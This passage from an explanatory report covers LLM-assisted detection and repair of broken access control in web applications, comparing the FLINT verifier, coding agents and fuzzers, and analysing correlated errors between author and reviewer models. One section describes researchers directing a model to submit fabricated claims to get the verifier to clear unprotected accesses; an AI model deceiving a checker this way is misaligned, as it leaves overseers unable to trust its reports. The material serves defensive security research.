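Authority can also pass from a parent object to its child. In the earlier example of files attached to invoices, the flawed handler checked the invoice and then fetched a file by its own number. The bakery employee has authority 3 over her own invoice, but nothing connects the file to it, so her authority over the file is 0. Adding `File.invoice_id == invoice_id` to the query creates the connection:

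auth(file) = max(direct authority over the file, auth(invoice)) = max(0, 3) = 3

FLINT should then clear the corrected handler.

### Why the model may accuse but not clear

FLINT accepts the model's list of accesses without testing it, because an invented access adds at most a false alarm, which somebody can dismiss later. But it tests every check that the model cites, because an invented check could hide a real vulnerability.

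In one commerce platform, for example, staff with permission to manage customers could update a customer's details, but the handler searched all users, not just customers, for the person to update. A staff member could therefore change an administrator's email address, reset the password and take over the account. The model's response to FLINT's objection was that no further restriction was needed. The verifier kept the finding because the permission defines what kind of work the staff member does, not which user the request may change.

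Many products use the opposite arrangement. In GitLab's security review agent, for example, a second pass removes findings that look like false alarms. This saves reading time, but it lets a model dismiss a real error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which coding agents filtered out most false alarms from security analysers, at the risk of also suppressing real vulnerabilities.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) measured that risk on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed 27.5% to 45% of the confirmed bugs, depending on the set-up. The study's own tool, EVIDENT, has a model write supporting code around each warning and leaves the decision to static analysis. EVIDENT dismissed 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the 40 bugs. The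 set-ups that let GPT-5.5 decide still had slightly higher overall accuracy because there were four times as many false alarms as bugs, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reviewer's clearances are safe.

These were kernel bugs, and models may judge web authorization differently. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, also found that coding agents tended to declare C and C++ functions safe. On double frees, where a program releases the same memory twice, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 92% precision but only 21% recall. A tool that kept the model from deciding alone raised recall to 42% but lowered precision to 79%. On web endpoints, the agents that Yang and colleagues tested flagged more than 90% of the vulnerable versions. The models, prompts and errors all differed, so it isn't clear what explains the gap. But a team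 can't assume that an agent that rarely misses errors in one kind of code will be as reliable in another.

### What a clearance guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove that if FLINT clears an access, then on every path through the analysed code that reaches it, an earlier statement meets the four conditions for a sound access check. That statement can be either a check that ends the request or a query that returns only permitted rows. The request can't select an alternative that bypasses the test of the caller, and the statement must cover every value from the request that selects the row, either directly or through another object that the caller may access.

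In the corrected invoice handler, that statement is the query. It looks for the invoice number from the request and requires the invoice's account to match `current_user.account_id`, which comes from the caller's identity. If no row meets both conditions, the request returns nothing. FLINT gives full authority to a restricted query that is an object's only protection, and reading requires an authority of only 1, so FLINT can clear the handler. The flawed version has only `@login_required`, which doesn't check any particular invoice, so its authority stays at 0.

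The theorem depends on five assumptions, each of which could fail in the billing service:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| When the verifier follows a call, it reaches the function that really runs | Two modules define `can_read`, and the verifier follows the wrong one |
| The expression that the model names as the caller is the authenticated user | Login code outside the analysed extract fills `current_user` from a header that anyone can set |
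| An accepted permission function really decides whether this caller may access this object, at the stated level | `can_read(current_user, invoice)` ignores the invoice and returns true for every customer |
| A restricted query, or a link to a parent object, gives the level of authority that the certificate states | Every employee belongs to the account, but only managers may delete its invoices |
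| Checks attached to the route run before the handler | A configuration setting turns off the middleware that contains the check |

The manager rule matters most here because that assumption can fail even when the code has no error. Suppose the delete handler restricts its query to the caller's account, as the corrected read handler does. FLINT should clear the deletion, since the query ties the invoice to the caller and gives full authority. But the access matrix allows only managers to delete. FLINT separately reports routes that are open to the wrong role, and the theorem doesn't cover them. So a clearance means that a check of the right form protects the object, but somebody still has to compare that check with the intended policy.

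The theorem also covers only the accesses that the model listed. If the certificate omits the line that deletes an invoice, FLINT doesn't check that line. The theorem doesn't cover share links or other designs that give access to anyone who has a link.

### Results on 69 fixed vulnerabilities

For their main comparison, Yang and colleagues collected 69 pairs of endpoints from 35 repositories, with each pair showing an endpoint before and after a public fix. One repository supplied 15 of the pairs, so the researchers calculated percentages for each repository and averaged them. All the reviewers in this table except Semgrep's analyser used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, including Claude Code and Codex, which normally run on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

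| Reviewer | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| FLINT, all definite findings | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| FLINT, only findings for which the model described an attack | 47.9% | 4.5% | 46.2% |
| FLINT's certificate without verification | 71.0% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| The same model, auditing the same code directly | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
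| Semgrep's analyser | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |

Verification helps when the model sees only an extract. Without it, FLINT separated 38.8% of the pairs, little better than a direct audit. Removing the path calculation reduced the number of vulnerable versions flagged from 61 to 49, because FLINT missed twelve in which a check existed but wasn't on the path to the access. The share of pairs separated barely changed, because FLINT also raised fewer false alarms.

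The agents still did better than FLINT. Claude Code's advantage came mostly from flagging fewer fixed versions. FLINT doesn't let its model clear any access, so it kept reporting an access when developers had added a check it couldn't verify. Claude Code could read the surrounding code and judge the check sufficient. Codex flagged nearly as many fixed versions as FLINT did, and its advantage came mainly from flagging more of the vulnerable ones. ABSENTIA also leaves the verdict to a model, but it rarely flagged an error again after the fix when Duarte and colleagues tested it, so letting a model judge a fix doesn't necessarily produce many false alarms.

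The agents cost more than FLINT. Claude Code took a median of 167 seconds per endpoint, and both its cost and its running time were four to five times FLINT's. But FLINT costs only about $0.006 per endpoint, so many teams could afford either.

FLINT's figures are probably optimistic because Yang and colleagues developed it while running it on these test sets, adding general rules in response to crashes, parsing errors and missed data flows. Claude Code and Codex had no such tuning, so they might lead by more on new code. The results also vary between runs. When the model wrote a second set of certificates, FLINT again flagged 61 vulnerable versions, but the number of fixed versions it flagged rose from 21 to 34.

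FLINT did worse with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separating only 29.6% of the pairs. The larger model listed no access in 22 of 141 certificates, compared with 6 for the smaller model, and it cited fewer checks. The researchers had written their prompts with the smaller model, which may explain part of the difference. Teams should therefore retest such a system after changing its model, even if the new model is generally more capable.

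### Naming the right access

A reviewer can flag a vulnerable endpoint for the wrong reason. Yang and colleagues tested this on 41 vulnerable endpoints. They had found the vulnerabilities themselves and reproduced them with two accounts. Codex flagged 40 of the endpoints, Claude Code 34 and FLINT 33. But FLINT more often identified the access that the attack used, with 28 cases compared with 23 for Codex and 21 for Claude Code.

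One likely reason is that FLINT has to give a separate verdict on every listed access, so each of its findings is tied to a particular line. An agent asked for an endpoint's vulnerabilities can stop after describing a plausible problem elsewhere in the same function. The scoring may also have mattered, because an agent got credit only if it gave a location within five lines of the abused access. The team that built FLINT found all of these flaws, which favours FLINT, so the experiment doesn't show that it would keep its lead on flaws others found.

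The researchers also looked at confirmed vulnerabilities where they knew which access the attack used, and divided them by whether a misleading check was present:

| | FLINT | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right access named, misleading check present (32 cases) | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| Right access named, no check beyond login (43 cases) | 27 | 22 | 25 |

All three did somewhat worse when there was a misleading check. Claude Code, for example, succeeded 38% of the time with one and 51% without. FLINT's lead over the agents isn't statistically significant in either row, so these results don't establish that a verifier handles misleading checks better than an agent.

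### Fixes with one condition removed

In another test, the researchers took 33 working fixes and changed each so that the original attack succeeded again. Most changes replaced the required permission with a weaker one. The others made the check about somebody other than the caller, or logged a failure without ending the request. Every reviewer gave an answer in 31 of the cases:

| Change to the fix | Cases | FLINT | Claude Code | Codex | Same model, direct audit |
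|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker permission | 19 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Somebody other than the caller | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Failure doesn't end the request | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| All | 31 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 14 |

The direct audit usually noticed when a failed check didn't end the request, but it missed 15 of the 19 weaker permissions. To recognise a weak permission, a reviewer has to know what each permission means in that application. The definitions are often in other files, though the agents could look them up. FLINT instead relies on a permission's name and the level that the model declares. In two cases, it cleared an access because the name of a weaker permission didn't suggest reading. In three other cases, the model had listed no access, and two of those ended as leads.

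Claude Code both accepted the real fix and flagged the weakened one in 24 cases, Codex in 23, FLINT in 18 and the direct audit in 10. As with paired detection, these joint counts are more informative. An agent with access to the repository can therefore often tell when a check looks right but doesn't protect the object, at least when somebody has already directed it to the endpoint.

### False claims about checks

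Nothing prevents the agents from accepting a false argument. To test whether FLINT could make this mistake, Yang and colleagues gave it 2,926 fabricated claims that cited real lines of code as protection for accesses it had flagged. Some claims passed verification, mostly because they accurately described checks that didn't protect the access in question. Four claims cleared an access, all on a single endpoint that FLINT had flagged by mistake, where the claims happened to be true. None cleared an access known to be unprotected.

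The researchers also told a model to try to get flagged accesses cleared. In 34 rounds with 50,903 claims, the model never got the final version of FLINT to clear an access known to be unprotected. In the first round, an earlier version cleared three of 34 known vulnerabilities, and the researchers added a rule for every weakness that a round exposed. One late round exposed a weakness in a version they had already declared final. The result for the final version therefore includes attacks that it had already been changed to resist, and further rounds could well expose more weaknesses.

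### The 112 new vulnerabilities

Yang and colleagues searched 57 popular open-source applications and found new vulnerabilities in 44 of them. They confirmed each vulnerability with a working attack on a local copy of the application, using two accounts with the lowest privileges the endpoint accepts. They reported all the vulnerabilities to the developers.

| What was wrong | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
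| The check concerned the wrong object | 41 |
| There was no check | 40 |
| The request could choose whose permission the code checked | 12 |
| The check didn't stop the request | 9 |
| The permission was too weak for the operation | 5 |
| The check left out a value that selects the row | 4 |
| The request could set the owner | 1 |

In 82 cases the attacker could read data, in 17 change it, in 9 delete it and in 4 create it.

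The table counts the errors FLINT found, which may not reflect how common each error is. It may include only one case where a request set the owner because FLINT is weak at finding such errors. One of the known vulnerabilities FLINT missed in testing was a mass assignment in which the request supplied a reference to another object and the model hadn't listed the write. A reviewer that relied on FLINT would need another way to look for these errors.

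The paper is inconsistent about how many of these vulnerabilities are in very popular projects. The abstract says that 30 are in projects with more than 20,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The introduction says "most of them", and the results section gives 74, in 25 projects. 74 is about two thirds of the 112 vulnerabilities, which fits the introduction, so the abstract's figure may be out of date. The discrepancy doesn't affect whether the vulnerabilities are real, but anyone who cites the number should say which part of the paper it comes from.

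### Reports on whole applications

FLINT's reports are long. On five complete applications with 786 handlers in total, it cleared 335 (43%), made a definite finding on 385 (49%), and left 66 as leads. The definite findings included all five known vulnerabilities, but few reviewers would want to investigate about half of the handlers to find them.

FLINT therefore sorts its findings, putting first those where the model described an attack or where similar handlers have a stricter check. This top group has 42 handlers, or about 5%, and includes three of the five known vulnerabilities. The researchers read the 24 findings that were in the group only because the model had described an attack. They judged 8 to be real or plausible and 7 to have little impact, and rejected 9. A maintainer could read the whole top group, but would miss the other two known vulnerabilities by stopping there.

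The clearances are more reliable than the findings, but they aren't perfect. Of the 335 cleared handlers, 10 call code outside the analysed extract that might access data the model never listed. FLINT now marks such cases as leads. In a separate test on handlers in the same files as known vulnerabilities, the direct audit flagged nine that FLINT had cleared. Six were false alarms, two were real errors that FLINT had missed, and one record was unusable.

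Many of the remaining findings depend on policy. In one of the five applications, FLINT kept 111 findings on accesses that the model had classified as needing no restriction, mostly on pages apparently meant to be public. The model may well have been right, but FLINT doesn't clear an access on that basis. A person who knows which pages are public could dismiss those findings quickly, and a program could do so without relying on the model if an approved access matrix listed those pages.

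## Confirming a finding and repairing the code

In its report, a reviewer agent predicts how the program will respond to a certain request. A tester can confirm the prediction directly by sending the request to a running copy of the application and observing the result, as Yang and colleagues did with the flaws they found using FLINT. The tester needs two accounts with the lowest privileges that the endpoint accepts, because a request that succeeds for an administrator may be legitimate.

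### Two accounts and one invoice

To test the flawed invoice handler, the tester creates one employee at the bakery and one at the law firm. The law firm's employee creates invoice 1042 and puts a long random string, the marker, in its memo field. The tester then sends four requests:

| Caller | Request | Response | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's employee | `GET /api/invoices/1042` | 200 (success), with the marker | The invoice exists and its owner can read it |
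| Bakery employee | `GET /api/invoices/1041` | 200 | Her login works on this route |
| Visitor without a login | `GET /api/invoices/1042` | 401 (not logged in) | The invoice isn't open to everyone |
| Bakery employee | `GET /api/invoices/1042` | 200, with the marker | She can read the law firm's invoice |

The last request is the attack, which repeats the owner's request under the other identity. The other three are controls. Without them, a refusal might only mean that the bakery employee's session had expired or that invoice 1042 didn't exist. On the corrected handler, the attack returns "not found" and the controls give the same responses as before.

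The marker comes from the tests in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*. A random string that only the law firm's employee entered is very unlikely to appear in the bakery employee's response by accident. Some older tools instead compare the attacker's response with the owner's and report a flaw if the two are similar enough, but two error pages can also look alike.

For requests that change data, the tester also has to check what the application stored, because the response alone can be misleading. After the bakery employee tries to change the memo of invoice 1042, the tester reads that row in the database and opens the invoice again as the law firm's employee. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) describes a staff-management application that carried out a forbidden deletion but replied with a redirect that didn't mention success. It also describes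 a WordPress shop plugin that reported success when the request named an administrator who didn't exist, although it had updated nothing. Such tests should run on a separate copy of the application, create the data they destroy, and restore the original state afterwards, so that one test doesn't change the result of the next.

### When a success response proves nothing

Suppose the billing service publishes each company's name, address and tax number so that anyone who receives an invoice can check who sent it. The bakery employee requests `GET /api/companies/9` and receives the law firm's record, including any marker the tester put there. This looks just like the attack on the invoice, but the code has no authorization error because the record is meant to be public.

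If a visitor without a login also gets the record, it may well be public, but it could also be private data with even less protection than the tester thought. The test shows what the code allows, but whether the code should allow it depends on the policy, so the tester needs the access matrix for this step too. If the matrix doesn't cover company records, someone responsible for the product has to decide.

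### What the tests can't reach

A refused attack shows only that this request failed in this state of the application. Some errors appear only after careful preparation. To expose a flaw in the billing service's route for closing invoice disputes, for example, the tester might first need an invoice that is overdue, disputed and awaiting a reply. Other errors can be reached only from a role the tester has no account for, which is why the automated scanner in Khan's study never examined the role-based backends from the inside. A tool that discovers routes by following links will also miss a route that only the mobile app uses.

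A test can also make an error look easier to exploit than it is. The tester knows the law firm's invoice number because she created the invoice, but an attacker would have to guess or find it.

### BACFuzz

Dharmaadi and colleagues automated this kind of testing for web applications written in PHP. BACFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of altered requests in search of errors. The tester provides a running copy with some initial data and an account for each role, and BACFuzz does the rest:

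1. Crawling: it logs in under each role, follows links, submits forms, and records the requests that the browser sends.
2. Sorting: if a request appears only for a higher role, BACFuzz will test for a function-level failure. It tests the remaining requests for object-level failures.
3. Choosing what to alter: a language model, DeepSeek-V3, picks out the parameters that seem to identify an object or a function, such as `customer_id`.
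4. Attacking: BACFuzz sends the higher role's requests from a lower role's account, or replaces an identifier with another one that it recorded while crawling.
5. Checking the database: extra code in the PHP interpreter records every database command. BACFuzz reports an object-level failure if a command that changes data selects its row by the substituted identifier, and that identifier doesn't appear on the caller's own pages. For a function-level failure, a value from the request must appear in such a command, and the caller's pages must not offer the request.
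6. Repeating: it varies the attack up to ten times to rule out a coincidence.

BACFuzz detected 16 of 17 known errors, each within seven minutes of starting its attacks, after up to four hours of crawling. It also found 26 new ones, though the developers hadn't yet responded when the paper appeared. The paper lists 20 applications, but three of them have two known errors each and seem to be counted twice, which would leave 17 applications.

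BACFuzz missed only one known error, in the shop software PrestaShop. The request names a module, and the application converts the name to a number before it contacts the database, so BACFuzz could not find the value it had sent in the database command. Its false alarms came from four of the larger applications, where they outnumbered the new errors. Some were coincidental matches, such as between a request containing the value 1 and an unrelated command containing `customer_id = 1`. Others occurred because BACFuzz had created an object for the user after the crawl and then treated it as belonging to someone else.

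BACFuzz would miss the invoice flaw because it checks only commands that change the database, and reading an invoice changes nothing there. This is a serious gap, because most of the vulnerabilities that Yang and colleagues found let an attacker read data. Dharmaadi and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that BACFuzz can miss errors that appear only after a user has brought the application into a certain state. A test that searches the response for a marker can detect forbidden reads, but somebody has to plant the marker first.

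### Running the attack or rereading the code

Most of the work of running an attack is preparation. Somebody has to install the application with its database and any services it depends on, create accounts for each role, and add realistic data. After that, each request takes almost no effort. A second model that only rereads the code needs none of this preparation. In tests by Yang and colleagues, examining an endpoint with Claude Code cost 0.19 yuan, or about three US cents. Duarte and colleagues also had a model judge ABSENTIA's findings without a running application.

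Having a second model reread the code also covers parts that a test can't easily reach, such as the route for closing disputes. But the second model can make the same mistake as the first. It might also accept the token handler's permission check. A test that sends one deletion request from another account exposes the flaw.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a model's second reading of the code, though it isn't complete proof. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, people still rejected about 8% of the candidate findings that an agent had kept after testing them on the live sites. A failed attack is even weaker evidence that the code is safe, since the tester may have set it up wrong. Teams can sensibly use a second reading to decide which findings to test first, but not to discard any, since models sometimes dismiss real errors.

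### How well models repair known errors

Once a team has confirmed an error, it can ask a model to repair the code. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* tested this on 46 real vulnerabilities in six web applications. This collection, called BAC-BENCH, is unrelated to the detection benchmark of the same name on which Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA.

The study defines a repair in terms of requests. Let P(q) be what the intended policy decides about request q, and C(q) what the code decides. An application can go wrong in two ways:

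- Too open: Vuln = {q : P(q) = deny and C(q) = allow}
- Too strict: Over = {q : P(q) = allow and C(q) = deny}

A repair must remove from Vuln every request that exploits the reported error and add no requests to Over. The researchers checked this with two programs for each vulnerability. The attack test tries the known attack and detects whether it worked by looking for a marker for reads and checking the database contents for writes. The functional test checks that a legitimate user can still do what the affected code is for. They first ran both programs on the unpatched application to confirm that the attack succeeded and legitimate use worked. A patch counts as a repair only if it can be applied, compiles where necessary, and passes both tests.

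Eight models tried each vulnerability three times. They received a description of the error and of the attack, but no attack code. In the simplest set-up, they also received the files that the official patch had changed, and had to produce a patch in one turn. Two simple aids then improved the results:

- Apply-Feedback tries to apply the patch with Git, the usual program for managing versions of code. If Git refuses, the model sees the error message and can try again, up to five times.
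- Navigate-and-Locate shows the model a list of the repository's files and lets it request the ones it wants to read, over up to ten turns. The model no longer learns which files the official patch changed.

| Set-up | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 37.68% | 30.43% | 60.87% |
| With Apply-Feedback | 51.18% | 56.52% | 58.70% |
| With both aids | 66.03% | 75.36% | 73.19% |
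| Coding agent on the same model | | 78.99% (Claude Code) | 76.81% (Codex) |

Many of the early failures had little to do with security. Git rejected 37.5% of the one-turn patches, often because the model had miscounted lines or miscopied the surrounding code. It rejected 58% of Opus 4.8's one-turn patches, which largely explains that model's poor one-turn score. When the models received feedback, Git accepted 96% of their patches on average.

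Reading other files helped with the logic. In one patch for XWiki, a platform for shared documents, the model checked an account's `disabled` field, which doesn't exist. XWiki stores the opposite value in a field called `active`, but the model hadn't received the file that defines it.

Claude Code's small lead over Opus 4.8 with both aids may not mean much, because Claude Code's three runs ranged from 72% to 85%. The averages also depend heavily on one note-taking application, Usememos, which supplies 20 of the 46 vulnerabilities. Most of the errors became public around 2022, so the official fixes may have been in the models' training data. The researchers blocked network access and found almost no exact copies of those fixes, but a model could still have reused the idea behind one. Every task also began with a real error and a working attack, whereas a reviewer agent's unconfirmed report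 may be a false alarm. A model that "repairs" a false alarm could lock out legitimate users.

### Why the policy is the hard part

Across all set-ups, 2,735 patches could be applied and compiled, and 810 failed at least one test. The researchers had a model label the faults in each failing patch, and many patches had several. About 79% of the failing patches enforced a wrong or incomplete policy, 61% implemented their check unreliably, 36% left some of the affected operations unprotected, and 20% put a check in the wrong place. Three doctoral students labelled a sample of 108 patches without seeing the model's labels, and their majority view matched 93% of its labels on policy.

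The 79% may be somewhat too high. Under the study's rules, a policy is correct only if the patch blocks unauthorized access and preserves legitimate use, and each of these patches had failed a test of one or the other. The result still makes sense, because a reviewer needs only one request that the policy clearly forbids to report an error, while the author of the patch also has to decide what every other caller may do.

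Even the one-line correction to the invoice handler shows this. It admits only callers from the invoice's own account. The access matrix also lets the billing company's staff read every invoice, but the correction blocks them unless they have a separate route. The original handler doesn't mention staff, so a model that saw only that code would have no reason to make an exception for them.

### How wrong repairs fail

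Of the 810 failing patches, 588 preserved legitimate use but left the attack working. Another 169 stopped the attack but locked out legitimate users, and 53 failed both tests. The attack test detects patches that leave access open, and the functional test detects those that are too strict, but each covers only the cases somebody included.

Suppose that the billing service's delete handler checks only the login, and a reviewer agent reports that an ordinary bakery employee can delete the law firm's invoice. According to the matrix, only managers may delete invoices, and only those of their own company. Here are four plausible wrong repairs:

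| Repair | What is still wrong | Test that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Require the manager role | The bakery's manager can delete the law firm's invoices | The manager tries to delete invoice 1042 |
| Require the invoice's account to match the caller's | Any bakery employee can delete the bakery's invoices | An ordinary employee tries to delete invoice 1041 |
| Require a manager who created the invoice | Managers can't delete invoices that their colleagues created | The manager deletes a colleague's invoice |
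| Write a correct check in a function that the handler never calls | Nothing has changed | The reported attack |

The reported attack fails against three of these four repairs, so a team that only replays the attack would accept them. It still succeeds when the repair is a function that is never called. DeepSeek-V4 Pro produced such a repair for Usememos, writing an ownership check that the vulnerable handler never used.

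Human programmers make these mistakes too. Five of the 46 official patches failed at least one of the study's tests, so the maintainers' success rate was about 89%. Two of the five were for OpenEMR, a medical records system. One was supposed to limit prescriptions to authorized staff, but it checked for a permission called `prescriptions`, which the system stores as `rx`. The check failed for everyone, so physicians couldn't write prescriptions until OpenEMR corrected the name about two months later.

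The other patch looked up an appointment in a list of the patient's own appointments. The search function returned the position of the match, starting from 0, and PHP treats 0 as false, so the patch refused patients access to the first appointment in their list. The error lasted nearly two years. A functional test with a single appointment would have caught it, but one that used the second appointment in a list would not.

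### Reviewing the patched code again

A patch is new authorization code, usually written quickly and with one attack in mind, so it needs its own review. The project's existing tests are unlikely to be enough. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, they mostly cover general functions and rarely include the roles and operations that a vulnerability involves.

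The second review should look beyond the changed lines. In 2023, the maintainers of Apache InLong, a system for moving data between applications, repaired a flaw that let users delete one another's data sources. Their patch protected the reported delete operation, as well as stopping and restarting a source, but not `forceDelete`, which deletes all the sources in a given data stream. Many of the models' patches added a check there without being told to, which led the researchers to test `forceDelete` and confirm that it was still vulnerable three years later. Apache published a fix in June 2026. A reviewer that had compared the patched operation with similar ones could have found the gap much earlier.

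Whether a patch works may depend on settings outside the patched file. For another OpenEMR flaw, a model added the right permission check to a page of patient reports, but the stored configuration still granted that permission to the front-office and accounting groups, so those users could still open the reports.

The reviewer agent should receive the patched code, the other operations on the same object, and any stored permissions that the new check relies on. The tester should rerun the original attack, the legitimate requests, and one request for each neighbouring cell of the access matrix. Reviewers sometimes flag sound repairs, as they did in experiments by Yang and colleagues. If the running copy and the two accounts are still available, the tester can check such a report in a few minutes.

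## Errors that the author and the reviewer share

A reviewer agent adds something only where it notices what the author agent missed, and the two often have a lot in common. They may run on the same model, or on models with similar training data. The reviewer may read the author's plan and comments and accept the reasoning behind an error. Or nobody may have told either agent the rule that the code breaks. Each cause needs a different remedy:

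| What the agents share | How it could hide the invoice flaw | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Model or training data | Both treat a login check as sufficient for a route like this | A reviewer on another model, or a different kind of check, such as a test with two accounts |
| Context | The author's notes say that the gateway compares accounts, so the reviewer doesn't check | A new session without the author's notes |
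| Missing policy | Both assume that invoices are shared documents | An access matrix approved by someone responsible for the product |

### The arithmetic of independent misses

ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 errors in its benchmark (63%) and missed 11. Suppose that a second reviewer has the same recall and that its misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one reviewer doesn't make a miss by the other any more likely. The share of errors that both miss is then

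(11/30)² ≈ 0.134.

Together, the two would miss about 13% of the errors. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce this to about 5%.

Real misses are rarely independent, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for an author and a reviewer, based on older research into software reliability. Let b(x) be the chance that the author makes an error on task x, and t(x) the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of tasks that end with an unnoticed error is

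P = mean(b) × mean(t) + Cov(b, t).

The covariance Cov(b, t) is positive when the reviewer tends to miss a larger share of errors on the tasks where the author makes more of them. Suppose that half of the billing service's handlers are simple and half are complicated. The author makes an error in 2% of the simple ones and 18% of the complicated ones, or 10% on average. The reviewer misses 10% of errors in simple handlers and 70% in complicated ones, or 40% on average. If the reviewer's miss rate were unrelated to the author's error rate, 10% × 40% = 4% of handlers would keep an unnoticed error. The actual figure is half of 2% × 10% plus half of 18% × 70%, which is 6.4%.

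The two agents in this example needn't share a model. Ghanem argues that a shared model increases the covariance, because a model tends to accept the same patterns it tends to write. He also makes a wider claim, that agents on one model would fail together when they build, defend and attack software. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

People share errors too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment from 1986 in which programmers independently wrote programs from the same specification. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A human reviewer may therefore share errors with a human author, or with a model trained on human code.

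### Errors that one reviewer misses every time

When Duarte and colleagues repeated ABSENTIA's audits of eight small applications, only two of the eight known errors turned up in some of the five runs and not in others, one in four runs and one in three. Independent runs would have produced very different results:

| Errors found | Observed | If each run had an independent 68% chance |
|---|---|---|
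| By one run, on average | 68% | 68% |
| By at least one of two runs, on average | 74% | 90% |
| By at least one of five runs | 75% | 99.7% |
| By all five runs | 50% | 15% |

ABSENTIA missed the same two errors in every run. The results were this consistent partly because it judges each route at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. The runs can't show whether another model would miss those errors too.

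The comparison of two models on 27 routes gives some evidence that different models miss the same errors. MiniMax-2.5 missed 8 of the errors and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 5. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.5 errors on average (8 × 5 / 27). Duarte and colleagues write that Sonnet 5 missed "an instance" that MiniMax-2.5 had reported. If that means exactly one, both models missed the same four errors and together found the other 23. An overlap of four or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

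How much a second model adds depends on which model comes first. Sonnet 5 found four of the eight errors that MiniMax-2.5 missed, but MiniMax-2.5 found only one of the five that Sonnet 5 missed. A team that already uses the stronger model would gain little from adding the weaker one. These counts are small and come from single runs. The code came from open-source projects, not from either model, so the comparison is between two reviewers rather than between an author and its reviewer.

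### Whether a different model helps

None of the studies in this section compares a model reviewing its own authorization code with another model reviewing the same code, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the first leaderboard the difference was only about two percentage points after the researchers controlled for accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from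 different companies.

A team can't use these percentages to estimate how often a second reviewer would notice what the first one missed, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. They do suggest that models share misconceptions. Kim and colleagues also show that when a model grades others by comparing their answers with its own, it overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This happens because it accepts any wrong answer that it would have given too.

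*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short texts, ten of them Python code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors (43%). One such review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (57%).

This seems to favour using a second model, though two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 texts without a failed session, they found 52% of the errors, compared with 57% for the mixed pair, and the difference isn't statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer for most of this material. The two models also missed more of the same errors than they would have if their misses were independent. In the mixed pair, the Claude review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review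 found 64. With independent misses, they would have found about 96 together, 11 more than they did.

On code alone, the author's own model, reviewing in a new session, had an average F1 of 41%, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt and 37% when GPT-5.4 also received the original request. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the study is a single-author preprint. Its scoring may also be uneven, because the program that matched reports to errors compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English.

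To plant an error, a model needs some knowledge that it is an error. Tests that use errors planted by a model therefore provide little evidence about the errors an author agent makes because it doesn't recognise them. Those are the errors that a reviewer running on the same model would be most likely to miss.

*Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models could find vulnerabilities that they had written without being told to. A program that checks logical proofs had confirmed that 89 pieces of their code were vulnerable. When each model was asked to check its own code for vulnerabilities, the models flagged 70 of the 89 (79%). A model can often recognise an error in review that it failed to avoid while writing, so review by the same model is worth having. But this figure doesn't show how many of the other 19 a different model would have caught, or how often the models would have flagged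 safe code.

A different kind of tool is less likely than a different language model to share the author's errors. Ghanem argues that static analysers and formal proofs can independently check for the types of error they cover. However, the analysers compared with ABSENTIA found none of the 30 authorization errors. A test with two accounts is more useful because the application's response doesn't depend on how any model reads the code.

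A team can also measure how much the errors of its own agents overlap. Ghanem proposes comparing the reviewer's miss rate on the author's errors with its miss rate on errors from another source. Suppose penetration testers find 20 authorization errors by the author agent, and the reviewer missed 9 of them (45%). The reviewer also misses 6 of 20 similar errors that programmers planted (30%). The ratio of the two rates is 1.5, and a value above 1 suggests shared errors. But with only 20 errors of each kind, a difference of three could easily be due to chance, and the planted errors may have been easier to catch.

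### Why reviewers shouldn't vote

When several reviewers examine the same code, accepting only the errors that most of them report discards those that a single reviewer notices, which are the main reason for adding reviewers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example from another field. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

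*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) found a similar problem in security. Its combined reviewer reported a vulnerability only if at least six of ten models agreed. In one detection task, nine of the ten models did better alone than the combined reviewer. The vote reduced false alarms in other tasks, as one would expect from a stricter rule.

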